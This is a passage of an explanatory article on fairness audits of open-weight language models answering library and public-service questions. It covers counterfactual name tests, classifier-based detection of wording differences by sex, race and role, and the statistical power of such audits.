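# Fairness audits of open-weight language models in libraries and other public information services

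## Open-weight models in information services, and what a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit is a systematic test of whether a service treats groups of people, or political views, differently. Some libraries and government agencies now use a language model to answer questions from the public that staff at a reference desk or on a help line used to answer. Some of these services run on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may stay private.

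### One question and what shapes its answer

A woman applying for a job online emails her county library to ask how to upload her résumé and which file format is best. She signs the email Sarah Chen. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, used an email much like this one to test three open-weight models. Suppose the library has installed such a model on its own server, and the model writes the reply.

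The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produced. They encode the patterns by which the model processes a message and generates an answer. The developer, the company or institute that trained the model, fixed them before Chen wrote. The library is the deployer, the institution that puts the model into use. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. In the library experiment, the system prompt was one sentence that began "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest librarian from" and ended with the library's name.

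Many services also look up documents before they answer. In *Library-Led AI*, Rodriguez, Szydlowski and Cai (2025) describe the chatbot they built at San José State University. A search program matches the question with two to four documents from the library's own web pages and prepared answers. The chatbot then sends the model the question, those documents, any earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt. When testers found faults, the team edited the documents and the system prompt. Both can also introduce unfairness. For example, if the library's only guide to job applications is in English, a Spanish speaker may get a poorer answer regardless of the model's weights.

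The host is whoever runs the model on their computers, either the deployer or an outside company. Hosts choose the hardware and often the settings. Some also apply quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper machines. The parameters of a quantised copy therefore differ from those the developer released.

These roles often fall to different organisations. Liip's *Making Public Information More Accessible* describes the chatbot of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, which the State Chancellery deploys. The contractor Liip supplies the software that selects official documents, Mistral AI developed the model, and Infomaniak hosts it. Any of these organisations can be replaced. Liip also runs two versions of a chatbot on the city of Zurich's official web content, one of which is reserved for open models. According to Liip's *Apertus after 8 months*,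 Liip switched the open version to the Swiss model Apertus in September 2025 and changed its host in April 2026, while keeping the same documents and retrieval software. An audit from the summer of 2025 would therefore have tested different weights from those in use that winter.

### Why institutions choose open weights, and what they take on

A question to a reference desk can reveal an illness, a debt or a problem with immigration papers. *Open-Weight AI Models for Local and Private Use* (Ontario Council of University Libraries, 2026) presents models that run on a local workstation or laptop as a better fit with librarians' duty of privacy than commercial chatbots. Dartmouth (2026) similarly tells its researchers that prompts to its local models never leave the college's servers. *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (Digital Government, 2025) reports that the Dutch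 government gives privacy, security and digital autonomy as its reasons for Vlam-chat, an assistant for civil servants that is to run in a government data centre.

Open-weight models can also cost less than closed ones, but saving money can conflict with protecting privacy. *Running on Open Weights*, from the AI Lab at the City University of New York (CUNY), which has about 225,000 degree-seeking students, compares prices as of July 2026. Leading closed models cost $12 to $30 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill), while the open-weight models that the lab uses cost $0.87 to $4.40. The lab buys this service from outside hosts. It can change hosts without changing models, but its users' questions still go to another company's computers. An institution that wants the full privacy benefit has to host the model itself, and the price per token is then a poor guide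 to what it will spend. Eight Dutch ministries, which together have some 26,500 civil servants, committed to Vlam-chat in advance partly to share the heavy investment in hosting and development.

Control over versions matters most for auditing. A company that serves a closed model can change or retire it on its own schedule. A downloaded copy stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so an institution can test a set of weights, put those same weights into service, and repeat the test later. However, the developer cannot repair a fault in the library's copy, so the deployer has to notice the fault and act on it.

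Running the software also takes skill. *Running open LLM models* (2025), from the British civic technology charity mySociety, describes its writer's trouble getting a local model to use a computer's graphics processor. Rodriguez and colleagues at San José State looked into local hosting in 2023 and found no feasible way to do it. Open weights also do not show an auditor how a model was trained. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* contrasts Mixtral, whose developer released the weights but not the full training data, with Apertus, whose developers published both. An auditor cannot search the training texts of a model like Mixtral for the origin of a bias, and must test what the model does. Deployers in some places also have legal duties.

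### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness requires that outcomes not differ between groups defined by a trait such as race or sex. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Computer scientists developed these definitions for decisions about people. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) illustrates the tension between them with job interviews. An employer adjusts a model that had favoured men, and a man who then misses out on an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications received one.

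Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its mathematical form. Let M(x) be the set of probabilities with which a system gives person x each possible outcome. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. People who do not differ in any relevant way must face the same odds. Group fairness, in the version called statistical parity, applies D to the average odds of two whole groups and asks that the result be close to zero.

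A service can pass the group test and fail the individual one. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patrons send a library the same two questions, and an auditor counts the complete answers.

| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a résumé | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Recovering an email password | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Both together | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The averages are equal, but a member of group B who asks about a résumé has a 60% chance of a complete answer, while a member of group A who asks the same question has a 100% chance. The difference between these probabilities should be 0 but is 0.4. Even breaking the results down by question would miss some cases of unfairness. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes a hypothetical system that accepts eight in ten women by lottery but judges men by another rule. The acceptance rates for men and women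 can be identical even though a well-qualified woman can be rejected by chance.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose every patron has a 100% chance of a complete answer to a résumé question and a 60% chance of one to a password question. If group A sends 80 résumé questions and 20 password questions, and group B the reverse, group A can expect 92 complete answers and group B 68. Patrons with the same question are treated equally, but group B is still served worse. Binns argues that such conflicts come from applying the measures bluntly, and that both measures express the same moral concerns. On that view, the library should ask why its password answers are poor and whom they harm, which seems more useful than choosing one measure over the other.

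Each idea has a practical weakness. Group measures depend on the categories an auditor picks, so a service can pass if it is fair on average to women and to Black patrons, even if it is unfair to Black women. Individual fairness requires someone to define the measure d by deciding which differences between people are relevant. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be open to public debate.

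### What an audit can compare

The table shows the number of complete answers, but an auditor could have compared wording instead. Wording is the easiest to compare, because a computer can tally words in thousands of replies without anyone checking which replies are right. It is also the most limited measure, because two replies can be indistinguishable in vocabulary and still differ in accuracy or depth, as Wang, Clark and Peña point out. If one patron reads that a form is due on 30 April and another reads that it is due on 30 June, the wording barely differs, but one of them could miss the deadline.

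To compare accuracy, the auditor needs correct answers to check against, so these audits are slower and limited to questions with settled answers. The auditor can measure the refusal rate, the share of questions a model declines to answer, without knowing the correct answers. A gap in this rate between groups means that people in some groups are more likely to get no answer. A low rate is not necessarily good, since a model that never declines may be guessing. The auditor also has to decide how to count a polite reply that leaves out the information requested.

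These comparisons can all reveal a demographic disparity, a measured difference in the answers that different groups of users receive to the same question. Political slant concerns the subject of the question more than the person who asks it. A viewpoint disparity is a measured difference in how a model treats comparable political positions, parties, governments or countries. This measurement depends on which subjects count as comparable. Two parties with different records call for different descriptions, so unequal praise does not prove slant, and people who disagree about the parties will often disagree about the test. Viewpoint disparities can also involve accuracy and refusals, since a model may describe one government's record correctly and decline to discuss another's.

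### The counterfactual test

Auditors usually isolate the effect of a single feature with a counterfactual test, in which they send the same question many times, change only that feature, and compare the answers. Social scientists did this with names on job applications long before chatbots existed. For an information service, the auditor starts with a question the public really asks and writes versions that differ only in a demographic cue, which is a hint about who the user is, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity. For example, the auditor might send Sarah Chen's email again under the name Sarah Miller. To test for slant, the auditor keeps the user's details the same and changes the party or country in the question.

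This design avoids much of the difficulty of measuring similarity, because the two messages are identical apart from the cue. A single name, however, may also suggest an age or a famous person. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, therefore uses two names for each group, to separate the effect of a name from that of a group. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the weights, system prompt, documents and host. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compare only the replies to the opening message, because a real user might write a different second message once the first replies differ.

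Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same email sent twice can get two different replies. A single pair of replies therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the change in the email or from chance. The auditor needs to collect many replies to each version, score them all in the same way, and check whether replies to different versions differ more than replies to the same version. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls the variation among replies to the same version the floor and recommends reporting it beside every result.

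The arithmetic can mislead. Suppose that a reply names the right file format with probability p for one name and q for the other. Take one independent reply to each. The chance that exactly one of them names the format, known as the flip rate, is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [the average of the two floors] + (p − q)²,

where the floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the floors are 0.32 and 0.42, their average is 0.37, and the flip rate is 0.38. A gap of ten percentage points in service has moved the flip rate by one. An auditor who sees only the 0.38 might raise a false alarm, and one who subtracts the floor might dismiss a real gap. It is safer to compare 80% with 70% directly and test which way the difference runs.

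Sensitivity to trivial changes of phrasing, like random variation, can explain a difference in a model's answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter comparison, in which the effect of the cue must also exceed the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the same. If replacing "Can you explain" with "Could you explain" shifts the answers as much as a new surname does, the auditor has shown that the model is sensitive to phrasing but has little evidence of bias.

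### When a difference is appropriate

A difference that remains after these checks is real, but it may be harmless or even right. If Chen asks for short steps in plain words, she should get a simpler reply than a patron who didn't ask for them. But if the service simplifies her reply because of her surname, she loses detail she never agreed to give up.

Sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. Where the law sets different pension ages for men and women, a chatbot that tells everyone the same age gives at least one group the wrong answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticises fairness tests that count every distinction between groups as unfair, and introduces separate measures of whether a model can treat groups differently and whether it does so only when it should. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that rigidly requiring identical treatment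 can produce serious factual errors.

A user's name is a weaker reason to vary a reply than a stated need. Eloundou and colleagues note that nobody can reliably infer a person's race or sex from a name, which is a reason to ignore it. But they also see a case for considering names in some contexts, because replies adapted to the likely user might be more useful on average. They are most concerned about differences that lower the quality of a reply or repeat a harmful stereotype. For stated roles, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, accept that a librarian may write more formally to a professor than to a student, as long as the change of tone does not reinforce an unfair hierarchy.

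A harder case to judge is one in which a patron writes in hesitant English and the model, without being asked, replies in very simple sentences. She may find this considerate, or she may notice that the reply left out the scam warning that other patrons got. A word count can detect the difference but can't determine whether the library should accept it. Wang, Clark and Peña leave that judgement to librarians and the communities they serve.

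## An audit of three open-weight models answering library questions

Librarians are the obvious standard for judging a model that does part of their work. Researchers have audited librarians since 2005 by sending them emails that differ only in the signed name.

### How evenly librarians answer email

In the autumn of 2005, Shachaf and Horowitz of Indiana University emailed the reference desks of 23 large academic libraries once a week for six weeks, using a different name each week: Mary Anderson, Moshe Cohen, Ahmed Ibrahim, Latoya Johnson, Rosa Manuz and Chang Su. They concluded in *Are virtual reference services color blind?* (2006) that librarians served African Americans and Arabs less well than White, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish students.

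The figures support this conclusion only weakly. *Beneath the Wires* (Shachaf and Horowitz, 2006), a conference paper on the same 138 emails, reports average response times ranging from 0.4 days for Cohen to 3.4 for Johnson and 3.6 for Ibrahim. Speed was the only measure on which the names differed significantly. Anderson's and Johnson's emails went out at a weekend, so Johnson's wait is comparable only with Anderson's 1.5 days, and the difference between those two was not significant. Ibrahim waited significantly longer than Cohen, Manuz and Su. But each name's emails went out in a different week, so anything that slowed the libraries in Ibrahim's week would also look like bias against him. *Virtual Racism Rears its Head* (Furlan, 2007), a review of the study, adds that a few very late replies could have skewed the averages, and that the researchers gave no evidence that people associate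 the names with the intended groups.

A larger follow-up did not confirm the result. Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz (2008), in *Service equality in virtual reference*, analysed 676 emails, including the original 138. They added 31 academic libraries, this time using all six names every week, and 88 public libraries. For the public libraries they chose four names that an earlier study of job applications had checked for the race and sex they suggest: Latoya Jones, Tyrone Jackson, Emily Baker and Todd Kelly. Librarians left 94 of the 352 public library emails unanswered, 25 from Kelly and 23 from each of the others. Speed, accuracy and completeness did not differ significantly in either kind of library. In the academic libraries, Ibrahim's average wait was now about 15 hours and Anderson's about 31, the reverse of the original order. (The two papers count differently: the first averages over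 every message received, and the second takes one time for each request.)

One difference in the follow-up was significant. Academic librarians greeted Chang Su by first name in 16% of cases and the other five in 37% to 48%, probably because they were unsure which part of a Chinese name comes first. The study's sample may be biased because its ethics committee required library managers to consent in advance. Fewer than a quarter of those invited agreed, and they may have been the ones most confident of their staff's fairness.

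*Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision* (Goldstein, 2022) reviews a 2021 audit by Hamer, who sent 144 emails to 24 academic libraries in England under six women's names. Ebunoluwa Nweke, the Black African persona, was the least likely to receive a reply or an answer. Zhao Jinghua received the best service overall, although librarians often addressed her wrongly. Hamer saw some evidence of unconscious bias. Goldstein considers that conclusion premature, because 158 replies divided among six names are too few to distinguish bias from ordinary variation, and no group did consistently better than the rest across related measures.

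For *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, the largest audit and one of the most recent, Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023) sent 1,960 emails to 505 American public and academic libraries, varying the race and sex suggested by the sender's name. They found equal service overall, though librarians at times favoured the White woman in both kinds of library and the Black man in academic ones. *Online Service Equality in Public Libraries* (2023), also from Indiana University, reports mostly equal service in more than a thousand replies, but White users received more emails than Black users, and women received more and friendlier replies than men. More emails do not necessarily mean better service. In their first audit, Shachaf and Horowitz treated a string of messages without an answer as a sign of poor service.

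The two audits that reported the clearest racial disadvantage were the smallest. Wang and colleagues cite those two when they contrast their models' results with disparities among librarians. A model that treats everyone alike would be a smaller improvement on human service if measured against the larger audits.

### Names, questions and models

The library experiment asked language models three academic library questions from the 2005 audit: how a university's sports teams got their name, what the population of its city was in 1963 and 1993, and where to find material on the subject of one of the library's special collections. It also asked three public library questions about everyday computer problems: one patron needs to print, sign and return a form by email, another wants to upload a résumé, and a third has lost an email password. Wang and colleagues paired the academic questions with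 randomly chosen members of the Association of Research Libraries, and the public ones with 50 county library systems in California.

They then invented patrons in twelve equal groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic categories. First names came from the Social Security Administration's records of American baby names from 1880 to 2014, with common names more likely to be chosen. Surnames came from the 2010 census, which records how people with each surname describe their race. For example, 95.2% of people with the surname Wang are Asian, 2.6% are White and 0.3% are Black. After drawing a surname, the program drew a race in those proportions, and it repeated the process until the race matched the patron's group. Most patrons named Wang were therefore Asian, but a few could be White or Black.

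This procedure reflects the real population, but it makes race harder to infer than it was in the audits of librarians. The program chose first names by sex alone, so only the surname could indicate race, and many surnames that are common among Black Americans are also common among White Americans. A Black patron might be called Emily Johnson, which is a much weaker cue than Latoya Jones, a name used in the audits of librarians. Few surnames suggest "two or more races", one of the six categories. If the models treated these patrons alike, one possible reason is that the emails contained little information about race.

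Each email combined a name with a question and an institution, and ended with a line giving the patron's role, such as undergraduate, faculty member or outside user. The program picked the question, institution and role at random, so two emails usually differ in several ways, unlike the matched pairs of a strict counterfactual test. Differences other than the name should average out between the groups over thousands of emails, but they add noise. The public library emails use the same academic roles, which could produce odd combinations, such as someone labelled as faculty asking a county library for help with a lost password.

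The models were Llama-3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma-2 9B from Google and Ministral 8B from Mistral AI. The "8B" or "9B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and all three are small enough for an institution to run on its own equipment. The developers released them between June and October 2024, so a library choosing a model in late 2026 would have much newer options, and the results for these three may not apply to those.

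Each model wrote 2,500 replies for each kind of library (500 emails in each of five runs), making 15,000 replies across the three models. The temperature, which controls randomness, was a moderate 0.7. Depending on the model, replies averaged 165 to 222 words for academic library questions and 296 to 369 for public library questions.

The audit simulated its reference exchanges, so no patron read a reply or asked a follow-up question. The models had no catalogue or database to search, so any book title or 1963 city population they gave came from their parameters alone. The audit did not check whether the books existed or the figures were right. Every email was in standard written English, and a patron's dialect or an explicit statement of identity might draw a different response.

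### Guessing the patron from the reply

Wang and colleagues compared the replies using diagnostic classification, in which they trained simple programs called classifiers to guess a patron's group from the text of the reply alone. If the replies to women and men are alike, a classifier should guess the patron's sex correctly about half the time. With six racial categories of equal size, random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A score reliably above these levels means that the replies differ systematically between groups. The team calls the whole procedure the Fairness Evaluation Protocol. It needs only a model's replies, so a library could use it on closed models as well as open ones.

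A classifier works with numbers, so the team turned each reply into 50 of them, one for each of the 50 most frequent content words in that model's replies to that kind of library. The weighting scheme, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in the reply and less weight the more replies contain it. In its simplest form, the weight of a word in a reply is

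(number of times the word occurs in the reply) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of replies and n is the number that contain the word. If all 2,500 replies contain "library", its weight is log 1 = 0 everywhere, because it cannot help to tell one patron from another. A word that occurs in 250 of them gets a weight of log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula, but the principle is the same.

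This representation discards the order of the words and every word outside the top 50. A condescending phrase that appeared in one reply in a hundred would probably not show up. The team also deleted "Mr.", "Ms.", "Mrs." and "Miss", which would have revealed the patron's sex. Deleting them makes the test more useful for finding subtler differences, but it hides whether a patron receives a title at all, which the auditors of librarians had counted as a matter of courtesy.

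Three kinds of classifier then made the guesses, and one may detect a pattern that another misses. Logistic regression gives each word a fixed positive or negative value and adds up the values. A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, can also learn from combinations of words, such as "research" with "thank". XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

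A flexible classifier can memorise chance patterns in its training replies, so a high score on those replies would prove little. Each classifier was therefore trained on four of the five runs and tested on its guesses about the patrons in the fifth. Each run was held out once, which gave five accuracy scores per classifier. A t-test then checked whether the average of the five was further from chance than their scatter would explain.

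The audit runs nine tests for each kind of library and each trait, one for each pairing of three classifiers with three models. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With nine independent tests and no real differences, the probability of at least one false alarm at that threshold is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 9 ≈ 0.0056, which keeps the probability of any false alarm among the nine at 5% or less. The stricter threshold also makes the audit more likely to miss a real but small difference.

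### What the classifiers found

The table gives each classifier's accuracy as a margin above chance, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that passed the corrected threshold.

| Trait | Model | Library | Logistic regression | Multi-layer perceptron | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Llama-3.1 | Academic | 3.64* | 1.92 | 5.76* |
| Sex | Llama-3.1 | Public | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
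| Sex | Ministral | Academic | 1.32 | −0.40 | 0.88 |
| Sex | Ministral | Public | −1.64 | −0.76 | 1.56 |
| Sex | Gemma-2 | Academic | −1.12 | −0.12 | 0.92 |
| Sex | Gemma-2 | Public | −0.28 | −0.92 | 0.44 |
| Race or ethnicity | Llama-3.1 | Academic | 0.53 | −0.51 | 0.89 |
| Race or ethnicity | Llama-3.1 | Public | 0.25 | 0.49 | −1.43 |
| Race or ethnicity | Ministral | Academic | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.47 |
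| Race or ethnicity | Ministral | Public | 1.65 | 1.37 | 3.09 |
| Race or ethnicity | Gemma-2 | Academic | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| Race or ethnicity | Gemma-2 | Public | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Most of the margins are close to zero, and many are negative, as expected if the classifiers do no better than chance. Two of the 36 tests were significant, both for patrons' sex in Llama's academic replies. The larger margin was 5.76 points, with XGBoost correctly predicting the patron's sex for 55.76% of the replies. None of the 18 tests for race or ethnicity was significant.

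The highest margin for race was 3.09 points, for Ministral in the public library setting. XGBoost identified the right category for 19.8% of the replies there, against 16.7% by chance, and the other two classifiers also scored above chance. These results did not pass the threshold, so they are not evidence of unequal treatment, but nor are they evidence of equal treatment. Wang and colleagues accordingly report "no compelling evidence" of differences by race or ethnicity.

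### The word "dear"

When a classifier beat chance, the team used the protocol's second stage to look for the words responsible. They fitted a new logistic regression to all 2,500 of the model's replies and tested each of the 50 words against two criteria. First, the probability of so strong an association arising by chance had to be below 0.001, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 50 words. Second, the word's coefficient, which measures how strongly it points towards a man or a woman, had to be at least 0.69 in either direction. This is the natural logarithm of two, so it corresponds to a doubling or halving of the odds.

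"Dear" was the only word that met both criteria. Llama opened with "Dear" and the patron's name in 66.1% of its academic library replies to women and 48.4% of those to men. No word met both criteria in its public library replies.

The coefficient for "dear" was −5.96, which implies that each unit of the word's weight multiplies the odds that the patron is a man by about 0.0026, but a single "Dear" adds only a fraction of a unit. Women received a "Dear" in 66.1% of replies and men in 48.4%, so women's odds of receiving one were about twice as high. A rule that guesses "woman" whenever the reply contains the salutation, and "man" otherwise, would be right about 59% of the time, which is better than the trained classifiers did. A small margin in the table can therefore coexist with a fairly large difference in a single feature.

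It is debatable whether being greeted with "Dear" is a benefit. Shachaf and colleagues counted "Hello" and "Dear" as the same sign of courtesy, and on that measure Llama was more courteous to women. The public librarians in their audit had greeted men and women about equally often. A woman might also find "Dear" old-fashioned or too familiar. Wang and colleagues call the pattern mild, which seems right, since no one loses information by it. But it shows that Llama's replies depend on the sex a name suggests. Wang and colleagues offer two possible causes, neither of which they tested. The texts Llama learned from may contain more letters addressing women this way, or the people who rated its answers during training may have preferred extra politeness towards women.

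### How firm the result for race is

The protocol comes from a 2025 study by the team's lead author and others, which covered only academic libraries. The study used the same three open-weight models and three closed ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the closed models showed a significant difference by sex or race, so the lack of a clear racial difference is not limited to small models.

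The academic half of the 2026 audit, however, appears to reanalyze the replies from the earlier study, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. For all three open-weight models, the average length of the academic replies is the same to the word in both studies, and Llama's rates of "dear" differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

In the 2025 analysis, the classifiers used 120 of Llama's words instead of 50, and logistic regression guessed the patron's race correctly for 18.6% of the replies. This was only 1.93 percentage points above chance, but it passed the corrected significance threshold. With 50 words, the margin is 0.53 points and does not pass. No single word accounted for the earlier result, so any real signal would be spread thinly over many words, and a shorter list could easily miss it. The earlier result may equally have been a false alarm. In either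 case, the finding of no significant difference by race depends partly on how many words the analysts counted.

For evidence about the quality of answers, Wang and colleagues point to OpenAI's study of names, by Eloundou and colleagues, which found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses between names associated with different sexes or races. That result is reassuring, but it concerns a closed model, not the three open-weight models. Nobody in either library study scored whether those three gave complete steps for recovering a password or recommended real books. The auditors of librarians did score completeness, and the 2008 follow-up also checked some of the answers against census figures and library catalogues. Comparing models directly with librarians would require scoring both in the same way.

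### Faculty, students and outsiders

Replies did differ strongly with the patron's stated role. The 2026 audit reports results only for sex and race, but the 2025 study also used the classifiers to predict which of the six roles the email had given. The next table shows the best result from the three classifiers for each model in that study, in percentage points above chance.

| Model | Sex | Race or ethnicity | Role |
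|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.00* | 1.93* | 11.05* |
| Ministral 8B | 1.40 | 1.37 | 6.97* |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.72 | 1.09 | 13.85* |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | −0.23 | 12.97* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 2.33 | 37.73* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.85 | 0.24 | 25.43* |

There are six roles and six racial categories, so the last two columns have the same chance level and can be compared. XGBoost predicted the right role for 54% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. These results also show that the protocol can detect a difference when an email states the relevant fact outright and the language model responds to it.

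The words that differed between user groups concern politeness and library work. Compared with undergraduates, faculty members more often received replies with "research" and "regards", and staff more often received "thank". Outside users were less likely to see "dear" or "access". The 2025 study interprets these patterns as accommodation rather than discrimination, meaning that the models adapted to their readers as a professional librarian would.

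There is a good argument for treating roles differently, because a patron's role can change what the library is allowed to do. Shachaf and colleagues found that most of the academic libraries in their audit restricted email service for people outside the university. Licences also often prevent a library from sending them articles. A professor and an outsider who ask for the same article should then get different instructions. The email also states the role, so the model does not have to guess it.

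But that argument hardly applies to the questions in this experiment. A city's population in 1963 and the origin of a team's name are the same whoever asks. Only the question about special collections could reasonably lead to different advice on what the patron may borrow or read. Yet "census" appeared somewhat more often in replies to faculty members, graduate students and outside users than in those to undergraduates. The 2025 study explains that people with research backgrounds are likely to want more detail about the data. But an undergraduate who has to cite a population figure needs its source just as much, and gets a poorer answer to the same question if the model leaves the source out.

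The word "access" raises a similar doubt. It was rare in replies to outside users, who are the least likely to have access to a university's collections and the most likely to need the rules explained. One suggested explanation is that the models assumed these patrons already had access or needed some other kind of help. But the replies might have explained the rules in other words, which a count of "access" would miss.

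The models also differed in how they accommodated different users. GPT-4o was much more likely to use "dear" with faculty members than with undergraduates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less likely to, and Ministral made no such distinction. GPT-4o and Gemini are therefore unlikely to be following the same professional norm. The 2025 study reports that "dear" was more common on average in replies to graduate students, but that average depends almost entirely on GPT-4o, whose coefficient was +53.6, compared with −11.1 for Llama and −15.2 for Gemini. The study suggests that graduate students' position between students and staff calls for a respectful but warm address, an explanation that fits GPT-4o at most.

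The 2025 study is more cautious about tone in its discussion than in its summary. It says that staff, alumni and outsiders might feel less welcome when "Dear" is missing, and leaves each library to decide whether to use one tone for everybody or adapt it to the reader. That seems reasonable for salutations, but differences in content need a stricter test, in which reviewers who cannot see the patron's role check whether each reply answers the question fully and names its source.

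## How large a difference the library audit could detect

The library audit found no significant difference by race, but it could have missed a real difference that was small compared with its random error. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) shows theoretically that when a test relies on diagnostic classification, its power depends on how accurately the classifier can guess and how many answers it classifies. The audit's published figures allow a rough estimate of its power, given some assumptions about how its errors arise.

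### The margin needed for significance

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Responsible Intelligence in Practice*, the current version of the library audit, tested each classifier on five runs of 500 replies. Suppose the replies contain no information about the patron, and each guess is right or wrong independently of the others. The accuracy in one run then varies by chance around p, which is 1/2 for sex and 1/6 for race, with a standard deviation of

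√(p(1 − p) / 500).

The standard error of a single run is 2.24 percentage points for sex and 1.67 for race. Averaging five runs divides it by √5, to 1.0 point for sex and 0.75 for race.

The t-test divides the average margin by a standard error estimated from the five scores themselves. Five scores (four degrees of freedom) give only a rough estimate of that error, so the average margin must be larger to count as significant. At the audit's corrected threshold of 0.0056, it must be about 5.4 times the standard error, compared with 2.8 times if the error were known.

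| Percentage points above chance | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the five-run average | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Observed margin needed for significance | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| True margin that the test would detect 80% of the time | about 7 | nearly 6 |

The last row is higher because chance can lower the observed margin or widen the scatter. A true margin of exactly 5.4 points for sex would pass just over half the time.

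These figures assume that the five scores vary as much as expected by chance. That is about right on average, since the intervals in Wang and colleagues' 2025 study imply typical standard errors of 0.92 points for sex and 0.82 for race. But the standard error varies widely between tests, from 0.36 to 1.27 points for race among the models with 2,500 replies. A small margin can therefore pass if the five scores happen to be close together. In 2026, logistic regression passed with a margin of only 3.64 points for sex in Llama's academic replies, which implies a standard error of no more than 0.67.

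A program's margin over chance in guessing a patron's sex is also smaller than the difference in service it reflects. Suppose a model includes a scam warning in a share a of its replies to women and a share b of its replies to men. A program that guesses the patron's sex from the warning alone is right with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/2. If 90% of women and 80% of men get the warning, its margin over chance is 5 points, and the audit would probably report no significant difference.

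Biases found elsewhere are often smaller than that. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested models on up to 2,500 pairs of inputs, reports 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 percentage points and a maximum of 6.0. If a single feature of the library replies differed by 3.4 points, a classifier that relied on it would have a margin of 1.7 points.

### Ministral's replies and the patron's race

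The largest margin for race was 3.09 points, which XGBoost achieved on Ministral's public library replies. This corresponds to 494 correct guesses out of 2,500, where chance predicts about 417. The margin is about 4.15 times the expected standard error, short of the 5.4 required. If the five scores varied by a typical amount, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 0.014, which is above the corrected threshold.

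A pooled binomial test treats the 2,500 guesses as a single sample. If the guesses were random, the number correct would have a standard deviation of √(2,500 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 18.6. The observed 494 is 77 above expectation, so z, the distance from chance in standard deviations, is again about 4.15. But because this test takes the standard error as known, z only has to reach 2.8. The probability of a result this extreme by chance is about 1 in 30,000, low enough to remain significant after correction for all 36 of the audit's tests.

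The two tests use the same margin but differ in how precisely they treat its standard error as known. The pooled test has more power because it assumes that all 2,500 guesses are independent. This is reasonable within a single run, since the program that wrote the emails assigned patrons to groups at random. It is doubtful between runs, because the classifier tested on run 1 learned partly from run 2, and vice versa. If a word happens to be more common in replies to Asian patrons in both runs, both scores rise together, which makes the true standard error larger than the binomial formula gives. It would have to be about one and a half times the binomial value to bring the pooled result below the threshold.

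The t-test does not solve this problem either, because it estimates chance variation from the scatter of the scores, and scores that rise together do not look more scattered. A permutation test would solve it. The analyst shuffles the race labels among the patrons in each run, which breaks any link between race and reply, then retrains and retests the classifiers and records the margin. Several thousand shuffles show how often chance alone produces a margin of at least 3.09 points, taking into account the overlap between training runs. To allow for the nine tests, the analyst keeps the largest of the nine margins from each shuffle and compares 3.09 with those.

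*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains why the classifier must be retrained after each shuffle of the labels. Shuffling only the test labels tests whether one classifier beats chance, while the audit needs to test whether any classifier could learn to. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) cites an earlier recommendation to use permutation tests instead of t-tests and binomial tests. Wang and colleagues have released the code and analysis files for the 2026 audit, so another researcher could probably run the permutation test without generating new replies.

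A significant result would show that Ministral's wording varies with the patron's racial category, but not which group, if any, gets worse help. The Ministral result is best treated as unresolved until someone runs the test.

### A rule based on one word

Llama certainly uses "Dear" more often with women, so this difference can be used to check how well the classifiers work. Guessing "woman" whenever "Dear" appears is right 58.85% of the time.

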